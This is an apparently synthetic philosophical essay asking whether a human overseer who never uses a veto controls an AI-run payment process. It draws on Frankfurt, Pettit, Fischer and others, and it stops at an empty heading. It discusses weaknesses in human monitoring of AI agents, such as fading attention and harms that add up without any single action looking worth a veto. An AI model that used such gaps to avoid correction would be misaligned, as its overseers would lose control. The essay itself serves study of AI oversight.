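# Unused veto power and human control over AI-run organizational processes

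## What an unused veto is, and why its standing is disputed

An unused veto is a power to stop or reverse decisions, where the holder has never used that power or has not used it for a long time. Heads of state, legislatures, company boards and senior doctors hold such powers. A newer kind has appeared as organizations hand whole streams of work to AI systems. In an AI-run process, software makes decisions and carries them out without anyone approving each one, while a person keeps the power to step in. The overseer is the person or body that can stop or reverse what the process does, and a dormant veto is one that has gone unused for a long time.

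People disagree about whether an overseer who never steps in still controls the process. The answer matters to lawmakers because the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk AI systems, and a person who could intervene but never does is probably the cheapest kind of oversight a company can provide.

A hypothetical mid-sized manufacturer uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, to choose suppliers, match invoices to orders and send payments. A finance manager can see every payment and cancel any of them within 24 hours, but she has cancelled none in fourteen months. Does she control the payments?

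### What the question can mean

Someone who asks this may want to know whether her veto made any difference to what happened. It could have, even though she never used it. If the engineers who set up the agents kept payments to new suppliers small because they knew she would be checking, her power shaped fourteen months of payments. If they gave her no thought, it may have had no effect. The answer depends only on what philosophers call the actual sequence, which is the chain of events that led to an outcome, leaving out whatever merely would have happened.

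Or the person asking may want to know whether the veto would work today. Suppose a forged invoice goes through. The manager would have to notice it, recognize it as a forgery and cancel the payment within the 24 hours, and the bank would have to return the money. Her catch rate is the share of payments deserving a veto that she would stop in time. The veto's practical force is what it can achieve if she uses it, as opposed to what the company's rules say it can do. Fourteen months without a veto are little evidence of either, because her record would look the same whether no bad invoice had ever arrived or she had missed a dozen.

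The veto may also not work in a few years. Its holder probably learned to spot suspicious invoices by handling invoices, which she no longer does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe monitoring as the part of a supervisor's job that is hardest to do well over time, because attention drifts and anomalies become familiar. Her authority could weaken along with her skill. After five years without a cancellation, she may have to justify the first one to a purchasing department that has forgotten she has the power to cancel.

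Whether a veto has made a difference and whether it works today can have different answers. If every invoice was honest, a veto that made no difference for fourteen months may work perfectly today. A veto may also have influenced how the engineers set up the agents and since become useless.

### Control, influence and the power to stop

A rise in steel prices influences the company's payments by changing which supplier the agents pick, but it doesn't control the accounts department. Control involves steering towards an outcome and correcting course on the way. A person can take direct part in a process and still not control it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses weapons that select their own targets, and mentions an operator whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator has a causal influence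 on every shot but lacks the information and options needed to control any of them.

Having to approve each decision differs from being able to stop one, because a veto lets decisions go ahead when its holder does nothing. If the manager had to approve every payment, no supplier would be paid while she was on holiday, but since she only has a veto, all the money goes out on time. Engineers call someone who must approve each decision a human in the loop, and someone who watches and may intervene a human on the loop. Baum and colleagues explain why organizations drift towards the second arrangement with the example of a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she reviewed each action, she would be making all the decisions again, which would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

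They also describe a harm that a veto over single actions can miss. Their agent declines many meetings, each for a sound reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on the students the research leader has a duty to supervise. The manufacturer's agents could likewise choose a defensible supplier every time and still leave the company dependent on one firm, and the manager might never see a payment that looked worth cancelling.

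Much of this debate draws on the 1998 work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who distinguish two sorts of control. A person has guidance control over an action when it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. Regulative control includes the power to bring about a different outcome. A clerk who reads an invoice, finds it in order and pays it has guidance control over the payment. But if, unknown to him, the bank would have sent the same money at midnight on a standing instruction, he could not have kept the money in the account, so he lacked regulative control. The manager, by contrast, can keep the money in the account, but it is far from clear that any payment came from a decision of hers.

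Reasons-responsiveness is the disposition to recognize reasons and act on them. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, distinguishes recognizing reasons (receptivity) from acting on them (reactivity). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobic who falls short because he sees that he ought to go out and help someone in the street but cannot bring himself to do it. A manager who spots a dubious invoice but is afraid to challenge the head of purchasing has a milder version of the same problem. To find out whether someone responds to reasons, one asks what she would do if the reasons were different. For Fischer and Ravizza, this only tests the way of deciding that actually operated, and the person need not be able to bring the imagined situation about. Similarly, a smoke alarm is sensitive to smoke even when there is none, and one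 learns this by asking what it would do if there were smoke.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend these ideas from a single mind to people and machines working together, and propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. One is tracking, which means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, until someone worked out that it was following the wrong property by detecting snow in the background. The payment agents could likewise have a spotless record if they approve whatever comes from an address already in the ledger, a rule that works until a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox.

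On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of tracking, a system can follow the reasons of its designers or of policy-makers instead of those of the person operating it. The payments might therefore track the board's purchasing policy very well even if the manager does nothing to bring that about.

The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands it and can rightly be held responsible for what it does. The idea comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. Kozlovski stresses that a company cannot meet this condition just by declaring someone responsible. She needs training for the role, and the system has to make it technically feasible for her to act. So putting the manager's name on an organization chart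 does little to meet this condition if nobody taught her how the agents choose.

A counterfactual intervener is someone who did not step in but would have if things had gone differently. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the term standby cause for a factor that does nothing now but would restore a pattern if the pattern began to fail, as a hospital's backup generator would restore the lights. Whether the manager is a standby cause depends on her catch rate, because she would not restore the pattern if she would miss the forged invoice.

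### Two recent definitions of control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that regulators and engineers use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably, and they try to distinguish the two. They describe control as operational, exercised by people before or while a system acts, to prevent failures. Oversight, in their account, either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, correcting them or giving people an incentive to avoid future ones.

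The manager's role depends on when a payment is complete. If it is complete once the agents send it, her cancellation is a repair, and she exercises oversight. This resembles Manheim and Homewood's example of a bank that discovers a fraud in time to reverse the transaction. If the payment is complete only after the 24 hours have passed, she is part of the process and can prevent a loss, so her role is control. Manheim and Homewood discuss the same ambiguity in a factory where a person inspects what an automated line produces. One can describe the line and the inspector as a producer and an overseer, or as one system with a human in it. They leave the choice to management, but insist that it can affect how people run the system in practice.

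She has a stronger claim to control under an older definition that they quote from Herman (1981), which describes control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". She can terminate payments, and a capacity can exist without being used. But Manheim and Homewood hold that every kind of oversight requires the ability to detect failures. They also hold that announcing the presence of a human proves nothing, and that whoever deploys the system must argue that the supervision is sufficient for the particular risk. Fourteen months without a cancellation would not be enough to support that argument.

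*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) has a different starting point. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The "foregone conclusion" condition excludes whatever would happen without any action. People can count on the sun rising, for example, but nobody controls it. This standard is rather harsh on the manager. If the agents pay the right invoices whether or not she comes to work, then to her, correct payment looks much like the sunrise. Chin and colleagues also describe being in control as an active state, in which someone or something must be performing actions.

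Yet on their account, she can still count as exercising control. They describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and they say the decision may be to do nothing, in which case the loop returns to sensing. A manager who reads the payments every morning and decides to leave them alone is running this loop, while one who stopped reading in the third month is not, although both have cancelled the same number of payments. Chin and colleagues describe a case close to the second manager's, in which a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for her predictably does nothing and so drops out of it.

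Chin and colleagues take from cybernetics, the study of regulation in machines and organisms, the principle that a system needs enough capacity to cope with whatever happens around it. They add their own distinction between what a system can do and what it will do. A heater may be powerful enough to warm a room in a blizzard but run on a setting that never uses that power, and on a cold night only the setting matters. Similarly, the cancel button is part of what the manager can do, but on this account her control rests on what she would actually cancel on a busy Thursday. They also argue that capacity that is enough today may not be enough tomorrow.

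In their view, control is also relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company does not steer its trucks but can still control whether the parcels arrive. Similarly, the manager might control how much her company loses to fraud but not which supplier wins an order. Neither definition of control requires her to have cancelled anything in the past.

### Two opposed answers

Some philosophers hold that readiness to intervene is itself control. The best-known source is Harry Frankfurt, who thought that a driver coasting downhill, content with the car's speed and prepared to brake, is guiding the car. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci 2013) uses Frankfurt's idea to argue against causal theories, which identify a person's actions by what caused them, and builds an account of action on the intuition that control identifies agency. Supporters of this view can point out that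 a manager overseeing a process that runs well has nothing to correct. If control required corrections, she could gain control by replacing her agents with worse ones, which seems absurd.

Opponents reply that someone who did nothing contributed nothing. They argue that, unless somebody behaved differently because of the manager, the same money would have gone to the same suppliers on the same days over the past fourteen months without her. Their favourite case comes from Frankfurt himself. Black stands ready to force Jones's choice but never needs to, and most readers conclude that the act is Jones's own and that Black played no part in it. Opponents can add that readiness is easy to claim, because a manager who would have caught every forgery and one who would have caught none can both call themselves ready, and neither has a cancellation as evidence.

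Defenders of readiness object that, although the payments would have been the same without her, the company would have been exposed to the next forged invoice. They regard that protection as a large part of what people mean by control. Their opponents can accept that she protected the company and still deny that this makes her an author of last March's payments. In the same way, a parent who walks beside a child on a bicycle, with one hand just behind the saddle, may control whether the child falls without controlling where the bicycle goes.

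Much of the dispute is about whether the manager is part of the mechanism that produced the payments. If she is, her readiness to step in is part of how that mechanism works, and asking what she would have done is a fair test of it. Otherwise, what she would have done is a fact about her and not about the payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account favours including her, because it counts human operators as part of the system whose behaviour must respond to reasons. The story of Black and Jones, however, works only if Black is not part of the mechanism that produces Jones's action.

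## The coasting driver and the ball between posts

The best argument that the finance manager controls payments she has never cancelled starts from a theory of what it is to act. When Harry Frankfurt published *The Problem of Action* in 1978, most philosophers in the field thought that doing something differs from having it happen to you in what causes it. In Donald Davidson's classic 1963 version, someone flips a switch on purpose only if the right mental states cause the movement, such as a wish to light the room and a belief that flipping the switch will do so.

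Davidson himself saw that the right mental states can cause a movement in the wrong way. *Agentially Controlled Action*, a paper about the debate that followed, retells his best-known case. A climber is tired of holding the rope that keeps his friend from falling, and he forms the intention to let go. The intention horrifies him so much that he trembles and loses his grip. His intention caused the rope to slip, but he didn't let go on purpose, because he had no control over his hands when they opened.

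Frankfurt's remedy was to ask whether the person is guiding the movement while it is happening. Carter (2023), in *The Coast is Not Clear*, traces this to a complaint about causal theories. If only earlier causes matter, a man in the middle of an action can't know that he is acting from anything he is aware of at that moment. He has to infer it from how his movement came about, which seems an odd way to learn that one is acting.

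### A driver who never touches the wheel

Frankfurt's driver coasts downhill, moved only by gravity, and never brakes or steers. Frankfurt holds that the driver still guides the car, because he was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so "more or less effectively". A driver who would let the car leave the road isn't prepared to intervene, and one whose brakes and steering have failed can't do so effectively, however alert he is. The words "more or less" also cover a driver with worn brakes, so guidance can come in degrees.

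The example rests on Frankfurt's general idea that behaviour is purposive when something would correct it if an outside force pushed it off course. He adds that whatever explains the disturbance must not also explain the correction. Suppose a gust blows a kite to the left, bounces off a wall and blows it back. The kite ends up where it was, but nothing corrected its course, since the same gust explains both movements. A bird that beats one wing harder to hold its line in the gust is correcting its flight.

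Behaviour can be purposive without being anyone's action. Our pupils widen purposively when the light fades, but we don't guide the mechanism that adjusts them. For Frankfurt, behaviour is a person's action when the readiness to correct it is that person's own, even if nothing ever goes wrong and no correction is made.

Di Nucci describes guidance as a passive form of control to avoid circularity. If controlling were something we do, and doing something meant controlling a movement, each notion would depend on the other and neither would explain anything. Treating guidance as a capacity avoids this problem, because a person can have a capacity while doing nothing.

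If the same reasoning applies to the manufacturer, the fact that the manager has cancelled no payments is no evidence that they go out without her guidance. Fourteen months of good invoices gave her no reason to intervene, just as a long, smooth hill gives the coasting driver none. She guides the payments if she would cancel a bad one and if her cancellation would keep the money in the account.

### What the posts explain

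Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, reached a similar idea from a problem in social science. Economists like to explain behaviour by self-interest, but outside markets this often looks false. People return a phone call because it would be rude not to, and they help a friend because the friend asked. Pettit grants, for the sake of argument, that self-interest plays no part in such decisions, but suggests that it remains in the background. People follow custom and habit until a decision threatens to seriously harm their interests. Then "alarm bells" ring and they start to think about their own advantage.

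The bells must signal that something may be wrong. Pettit mentions a situation that isn't routine, one in which the person has already had a bad result, and one in which comparable people are doing better. Someone may also notice that their own behaviour has drifted although nothing around them has changed. How strong the signal must be varies from person to person.

But it isn't obvious what a cause can explain if it isn't operating. To answer this, Pettit imagines a ball that rolls in a straight line between posts. If a force knocked the ball sideways, the posts would dampen the blow or send the ball back to its path. No such force acts, so the ball never touches a post.

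The ball came to be rolling straight because something set it going in that direction. It would have set off in the same way without the posts.

The ball is still rolling straight a metre further on because, by Newton's laws, it keeps to its line unless a force pushes it aside, and none has. The posts did not keep it straight either, since someone could have taken them away while it was rolling without changing its course.

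If there had been a draught, or if someone had nudged the ball, it would have kept to its line only because of the posts. So the posts explain why the straight course would survive a range of possible disturbances, which Pettit calls resilience. A pattern can last because nothing happens to upset it, but it is resilient only if it would also have lasted had various things happened. The ball's course is resilient even on a calm day, just as a wine glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard.

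Explanations like this are common in science. Pettit's example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. If one sex becomes scarce, parents who produce more of it gain a reproductive advantage, and the numbers even out again. Fisher's account explains why the ratio would return if something upset it, but not how it arose in any species. Pettit reads the philosopher David Lewis on social conventions in the same way. Drivers keep to the right out of habit, without thinking about what they gain by it. Lewis wrote that if the habit stopped serving them, conscious reasoning would override it at once.

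A standby cause can also fail. Some sociologists explained unequal pay by saying that without it nobody would fill certain important but unattractive jobs. Pettit points out that if inequality declined and these jobs stood empty, everyone might notice the loss but be unable to fix it alone. Unequal pay would be resilient only if some central body, such as a government, was disposed to restore it. In Frankfurt's terms, people would be prepared to intervene but in no position to do so. An office has the same problem if everyone can see that the payments have gone wrong but nobody has the right to stop them.

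### Influence in the right direction

An overseer, unlike a post, is supposed to care where the ball goes. Pettit, writing about democracy in 2008, distinguished influence from control. Controlling something requires influencing it in a way that tends towards an outcome that suits the controller. An article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) illustrates the difference with a man who stands in the road waving his arms. He has influence because he distracts drivers and changes what they do, but he can't direct their movements unless they recognize his signals as having authority, as they would if he were a police officer.

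The manager would be like the man in the road if she cancelled every fiftieth payment, or any payment to a supplier whose name she couldn't pronounce. She would change what the company paid without bringing it closer to what she or the company wanted.

A veto that the manager never uses can still be an influence, if influence means changing the probability of an outcome. Suppose that in any month there is a one in ten chance that the agents will accept a forged invoice, and that the manager would stop four out of five such payments. She then reduces the company's chance of losing money to a forger that month from 10 per cent to 2 per cent. More generally, if p is the chance that the agents accept a forgery and c is her catch rate, the risk falls from p to p × (1 − c). In nine months out of ten the agents accept no forgery and she has nothing to stop, but the company was still safer at the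 start of those months because of her. If her catch rate were zero, she would have no influence, even though her record in those months would look the same.

Pettit has also argued that the people exercise a kind of control over an assembly chosen by lot. They set it up this way because they expect a random sample to want what the population wants, and they would have set it up differently if they had expected otherwise. A natural objection is that once the assembly is sitting, the people can do nothing more to make its decisions go their way. The same objection applies to a board that picks its payment agents because they choose suppliers much as the old purchasing staff did. It doesn't apply to the manager, who can still stop the next payment, so on this point she has a better claim to control than the board.

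### The passer-by with the wedge

Frankfurt's two conditions for guidance seem too broad. Imagine a pedestrian walking beside the coasting car with a wooden wedge, which she would throw under a wheel if the car swerved towards the school. Her aim is good. She meets both conditions, since she is prepared to intervene and is in a position to do so more or less effectively, yet few people would say that she is guiding the car.

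A defender of Frankfurt could accept that the pedestrian takes some part in the coasting. Di Nucci suggests in a footnote to *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that even Black, who stands ready to force Jones's choice, takes part in what Jones does because he can step in. But by that reasoning, everyone else on the street who has a wedge also takes part in the coasting, and the manager, the systems administrator and the bank's fraud desk would all guide the manufacturer's payments, though some of them have never heard of one another. If control is that easy to have, it isn't much of a safeguard.

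The important difference between the driver and the pedestrian may be that the driver can steer, brake and speed up, while the pedestrian can only stop the car. The philosopher Yair Levy proposes a condition of this kind, which *Agentially Controlled Action* labels "Capacity to Stop & Go". Levy holds that someone is acting only if they have the capacity and the opportunity, at that moment, both to stop the movement and to continue it. The manager looks more like the pedestrian. She can cancel a payment, but she can't send the order to a better supplier, and if the agents broke down she might be unable to make the payment herself.

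Another possible requirement is that the moving thing be one's own body. Helen Steward, who also explains action by a capacity, describes an ongoing power to prevent, stop, reverse or alter one's own motion, which a dancer has even when not thinking about each step. This requirement excludes the pedestrian, but also the manager, because a bank transfer is not part of her body.

A third condition is knowledge, which Di Nucci requires for intentional action. *Agentially Controlled Action* reports his example of a man who calls back a number shown on his phone. If he recognizes the number as his friend's, he intentionally calls his friend. If the friend got the number only yesterday and the man has no idea whose it is, he doesn't intentionally call his friend, although his fingers make the same movements. A payment to a forger would then count as something the manager did intentionally only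 if one could reasonably expect her to know, or find out, that it was going to a forger. This is a sensible limit on what she has to answer for, but it doesn't resolve the pedestrian's case, because the pedestrian knows what the car is doing.

### Prepared, or merely able

Alfred Mele, a defender of causal theories, argued against Frankfurt in 1997 that the driver can be acting without meeting either condition. In one of his cases, which Carter reports, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he decided to intervene. The driver never decides to, and he coasts down as he intended. Mele concludes that the coasting is the driver's action, although he was in no position to change it. In another case, a reckless driver has made up his mind to coast whatever happens. He isn't prepared to intervene, but he too seems to be coasting on purpose. Mele thinks the coasting is an action partly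 because the driver's desire and intention to coast cause it.

Carter, who wrote his essay as coursework for Mele, replies that a driver can be prepared to step in in two senses. The thick sense requires some desire or intention to step in if necessary, while the thin sense requires only the ability. The reckless driver is prepared in the thin sense, since his brakes work and nothing has paralysed him. His resolve not to brake is also a poor guide to what he would do. Carter imagines him heading for a cliff, determined not to stop, and then braking when he sees his whole family standing across the road.

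This reply may rescue Frankfurt's theory of action, but it is less help to anyone relying on a veto. A manager who has privately decided never to cancel a payment, because the head of purchasing makes a fuss, is prepared in the thin sense. Her company can truthfully tell an auditor that she can stop any payment. Perhaps a large enough fraud would change her mind, as the family in the road changed the driver's, but most forged invoices are not that serious. An overseer has to be prepared in the thick sense to protect the company.

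### When the process corrects itself

Gravity has no aims, so when the car coasts, it is easy to attribute the journey to the driver because there is nobody else to attribute it to. The payment agents, however, compare suppliers and switch to another if one runs out of stock. This is purposive behaviour by Frankfurt's own definition, because a mechanism corrects it when something interferes. That mechanism isn't the manager, who is ready to correct a process that already corrects itself.

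*Agentially Controlled Action* uses bodily processes like this to argue that the capacity to intervene is not enough for control. Its main example is breathing. We usually breathe without doing anything about it. Sensors in the brainstem and near the large arteries track the gases in the blood, and centres in the brainstem adjust the depth and rhythm of the breath. If the blood strays too far from its normal state, we feel out of breath and can then breathe deeply on purpose. If this capacity to intervene were enough for control, every breath we took would be our own action, including those we take when we are asleep.

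Philosophers on both sides regard ordinary breathing as something that merely happens, and defenders of the capacity view anticipated the difficulty this raises for them. Di Nucci replied that we can't suppress breathing or blinking indefinitely, and so don't really guide them. Levy likewise called our control over blinking limited and unstable, and thought swallowing an intermediate case. *Agentially Controlled Action* argues that some automatic movements have no such limit. A person can apparently suppress the swallowing reflex indefinitely if there is nothing in the mouth, and patients with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long stretches. A determined person could also manage their own posture all day. This would be miserable, but a hunger strike is miserable too, and eating is still an action. Besides, we can't keep an arm raised forever, because muscles tire, yet we still count raising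 it as something we do.

The defenders might say instead that we attend to our capacity to intervene when we breathe on purpose, but not when we breathe automatically. The paper argues that this condition causes problems on either reading. If we must have the capacity consciously in mind, the condition rules out changing gear, which practised drivers do without thinking about how they would correct a mistake. If it is enough that we could call the capacity to mind when needed, ordinary breathing qualifies again.

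This is probably the most damaging objection, because an AI-run process is more like breathing than like a coasting car. Many companies would have agents handle the ordinary invoices and software alert the manager when a payment looks unusual. The alert is like the feeling of being out of breath. If ordinary breaths are not our actions, it is hard to see why the ordinary payments would be her actions.

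*Agentially Controlled Action* holds that Frankfurt's driver does control the car, because he is doing more than he appears to. He has to watch the road and judge his speed to know that he doesn't need to brake, and he has to keep deciding to leave the car alone. Drawing on work by Wayne Wu, Denis Buehler and Chandra Sripada on attention and decision, the paper counts these as small causal interventions that go on throughout the drive. If the driver starts to brood about an argument at work, or shuts his eyes, he loses control of the car, though his hands and feet do no less than before.

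Calling the driver's attention an intervention stretches the word, since it changes nothing about how the car moves. A defender of Frankfurt can say that watching the road is part of being in a position to intervene effectively. Either way, both camps can accept that a manager who goes through the payments each morning and leaves them alone is like the watchful driver. They disagree about the manager who waits for an alert, who can intervene but isn't watching.

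Other critics think that guidance alone isn't enough for action, even when the driver is watchful. The German-language article *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie* argues that reasons are the causes that start an action, an aim gives it direction, and guidance carries it out. In the payments department, an invoice and the agents' matching rules start each payment and the company's purchasing policy gives it its aim, so the manager supplies at most the guidance.

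### What the manager controls if Pettit is right

Pettit claims much less than Frankfurt does. He doesn't say that a standby cause makes a movement anyone's action, so the breathing case isn't a counterexample to his view. A person's ability to take a deep breath helps to explain why their oxygen supply is resilient, whoever or whatever is responsible for the ordinary breaths.

Pettit's critics doubt that this gives him everything he wanted. *Invisible-hand Explanations* (Dayer-Tieffenbach, 2011) discusses explanations that present a social outcome as the unintended result of many self-interested choices. On Pettit's approach, such an explanation can miss the actual cause of the outcome and still identify what makes it resilient. Dayer-Tieffenbach finds it more promising to read these explanations as picking out the essential features of social life and leaving aside the accidental ones.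 Writing later as Tieffenbach (2016), she grants in *The virtual reality of the invisible hand* that self-interest in waiting is a helpful gloss, but doubts that it reconciles the economists' picture of the mind with the ordinary one. It might not, because a woman who would have stopped helping her friend if it had meant losing her house did not necessarily help him out of self-interest.

The same distinction applies to the manager and the payments. That she would have cancelled a forgery doesn't show that she decided on last March's steel order. The agents' comparison of suppliers explains why that order went where it did, while her readiness to cancel forgeries helps explain why the company's money would still have gone to genuine suppliers if someone had attempted a forgery in March.

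A veto fits this role better than it fits Frankfurt's. His corrections help a movement reach its end, as a touch on the wheel helps the car get down the hill. Cancelling a payment does not help that payment succeed. It only makes sense as a correction to the company's larger practice of paying its creditors what it owes them. So if the manager controls anything by being ready to cancel, she controls how well that practice would withstand disturbance.

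This control has gaps wherever there is no post. The manager may be able to stop a forged invoice or a bill that arrives twice, but probably not the slow drift towards a single supplier. Her control also depends on her own interests. Pettit thinks that economic interest made slave-holding resilient in the American South until the Civil War. Dayer-Tieffenbach retells the Scottish Enlightenment writer John Millar's theory that slavery died out in western Europe because it became cheaper for owners to pay their workers than to coerce them. Self-interest can sustain a practice while it is profitable and then end it. If the company starts to judge the manager by how few suppliers complain about late payment, she may let more doubtful invoices through, even though her power to stop them is unchanged.

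Resilience doesn't prove anyone is in control, either. Pettit describes how harsh criminal sentences might survive every attempt to soften them. Sooner or later someone commits an outrageous crime, the media report it, the public is furious, and politicians who want to win the next election promise tougher penalties. The pattern restores itself, and none of these people needs to be steering it. The payments might be resilient in a similar way, because suppliers complain when their money goes astray and the bank runs its own checks.

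Pettit allows that several standby causes can protect the same pattern. He also thinks that what makes a pattern resilient today has often helped it survive in the past, but nobody can assume this of the manager. She has cancelled nothing, so if a forger tried and failed during those fourteen months, somebody or something else stopped him. Her share of the control is the protection the company would lose if it removed only her veto. If the bank would catch every forgery she would, that share is close to nothing, however carefully she reads the list each morning. It is larger if she would recognize a false invoice that the bank would let through. If the engineers limited what the agents may spend because they knew she was watching, she has been more than a standby cause all along.

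## Black and Jones, with the overseer in Black's place

Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car because he is ready to intervene. But a story Frankfurt published nine years earlier seems to count against the finance manager. In it, a man named Black is just as ready to intervene, yet Frankfurt holds that his readiness had nothing to do with what happened.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked a principle that most philosophers then took for granted: a person is morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates the principle's appeal with Kurt, who steals John's lunch in a cafeteria. We blame Kurt until we learn that a bully coerced him, a neurological disorder compelled him or someone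 had brainwashed him. In each case he had to take the lunch, and it is natural to think this excuses him.

Frankfurt disagreed. A bully's threat leaves Kurt no alternative, but it is also why he steals. Frankfurt looked for cases in which something makes an action unavoidable without helping to cause it.

### Threats, and then Black

Frankfurt begins with Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Somebody then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so stubborn that no penalty could move him, the threat has no effect and he is responsible. If he panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible for the action. But he might also take the threat seriously enough that he would have given in to it, and still act only on his original reasons. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, though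 he admits it would be very hard to know which motive had moved Jones.

Frankfurt introduces Black to answer the objection that Jones could still have defied the threat and accepted the penalty. Black will go to great lengths to make Jones perform a certain action, but he would rather not reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide as Black wishes, Black does nothing. Otherwise he makes sure that Jones decides on the action and performs it. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, which could be a threat, a potion, hypnosis, or direct manipulation of Jones's brain and nerves. Black can predict the decision because, for example, Jones's face has always twitched before he chose one option and never before he chose the other.

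Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do exactly what Black wants, so Black never has to act. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but this played no part in leading him to act, and without Black he would have done the same thing for the same reasons. A machine could play Black's role, and so could natural forces with no will or design behind them. Frankfurt therefore proposes a narrower principle, that a person isn't responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

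Some philosophers reply that Jones did have an alternative. As the course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explain, Black's device needs an early sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given or withheld that sign. Fischer (2012), in *The Irrelevance of Counterfactual Intervention*, calls such alternatives "mere flickers of freedom" and thinks they matter as little as a pilgrim's choice between setting out at 7:00 and at 7:05. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* holds that anyone Frankfurt persuades has been taken in by a bad argument. The manager's case depends on the part of the story that few people dispute, which is that Jones did the deed and Black did nothing, and not on whether Frankfurt refuted the principle.

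### What the critics conclude about the overseer

Suppose the payment agents take Jones's place and the manager takes Black's. For fourteen months the agents have matched invoices and sent money while she stood ready to step in. If Black played no part in what Jones did, it is hard to see what part she played in the payments. Critics of the unused veto can set out their argument like this:

1. Jones acted for his own reasons, and nothing Black did was among the causes of his action.
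2. This is why Jones is fully responsible for the action, even though he could not have done otherwise.
3. Whoever controls an outcome must play some part in the events that really produced it.
4. So Black did not control what Jones did.
5. An overseer who has never intervened is related to an AI-run process as Black is related to Jones.
6. So that overseer has not controlled what the process did.

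The first two premises are Frankfurt's, and many philosophers who followed him accept them. In *The Inevitable*, by Fischer and Ravizza, Sam shoots a mayor without wavering, while Jack stands ready to force the shooting through a device in Sam's brain. Fischer and Ravizza write that Jack "plays absolutely no role" in Sam's decision and action. In Fischer's updated version, Black is a loyal Democrat whose computer, connected to a chip in Jones's head, would intervene if Jones showed any inclination to vote for anyone but Obama. Jones votes for Obama unprompted, so the computer only monitors him. Fischer calls Black an "untriggered ensurer" and holds that responsibility depends on the path events took, including what the people on it were disposed to do, and not on whether other paths were open.

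The critics themselves added the third premise, that control requires playing a part in what actually happened. Frankfurt says of Jones that "what action he performs is not up to him". If it isn't up to Jones, it might be up to Black, who ensures that the action will be done whatever Jones prefers. Jones settles only whether he does it on his own or under compulsion.

The critics can answer that if a natural chemical in the drinking water would have changed Jones's mind whenever he wavered, the outcome would have been just as certain and nobody would have controlled it. So making an outcome certain isn't enough for control. But Black, unlike the chemical, wants the outcome, and on Pettit's account, control is influence that tends towards what suits the controller. The critics would still say that Black had no influence in this case.

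Another of Fischer's variations poses more of a problem for the critics. Black tosses a fair coin just before Jones decides. If it lands heads, he will let Jones vote for Obama, and if it lands tails, he will make him vote for the other candidate. It lands heads, and Jones votes for Obama as before. Fischer uses the case to argue that chance need not deprive a person of control over a decision. The case also shows that the same events could occur whether Black would have protected the result or had an even chance of ruining it. Similarly, the manufacturer could see the same fourteen months of payments whether its manager was conscientious or capricious.

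Jones is also a person, unlike the agents, so we can still praise or blame him if we leave Black out of the story. If we leave out the manager, only the software and the people who built it, bought it and wrote its rules remain. The critics may find this alarming, but it doesn't weaken their argument, because a company's need for someone to answer for its payments doesn't make the manager the author of those payments.

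### A car with two sets of controls

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, explains the difference between guidance control and regulative control with a car. A driver who turns right, and could have turned left, has both. In a second case, the steering has a hidden fault that would take the car to the right even if the driver tried to go another way. He wants to go right, turns the wheel and never discovers the fault. Speaking as the driver, Fischer writes, "I control the car, but I do not have control over the car". The driver has guidance control because he steers the car just as he would if nothing were wrong, but he lacks regulative control because he couldn't have sent it anywhere else.

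In a footnote, Fischer replaces the fault with a driving instructor. The car now has dual controls, and the learner steers it to the right. If the learner had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have made the car go right. The learner still has guidance control without regulative control.

Fischer describes only the learner's control, but the instructor's seems to follow. She isn't guiding the car, because she isn't using her controls. But if they work and she could have used them to send the car left, she has regulative control. So two people can have different kinds of control over the same car at the same time.

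The critics' third premise is that whoever controls an outcome must play some part in producing it. This is plausible for guidance control but not for regulative control, which is a power to bring about something different. The instructor has that power even while sitting still. So the critics have shown at most that the manager lacks guidance control of the payments. She may still have regulative control over whether each payment goes out.

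But a veto gives her less than a second steering wheel would. She is like an instructor who has only a brake.

Driving instructors also do much more than wait. They choose a quiet road, tell the learner to turn at the lights and have usually spent weeks teaching the learner to check the mirror. Much of our sense that the instructor is in charge may come from these actual contributions. If a stranger got into the passenger seat and put a foot over the spare brake, we would probably be less willing to say that she controlled the journey. A manager who wrote the purchasing rules resembles the instructor, while one who inherited a login and a cancel button from her predecessor is more like the stranger.

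### Frankfurt against himself

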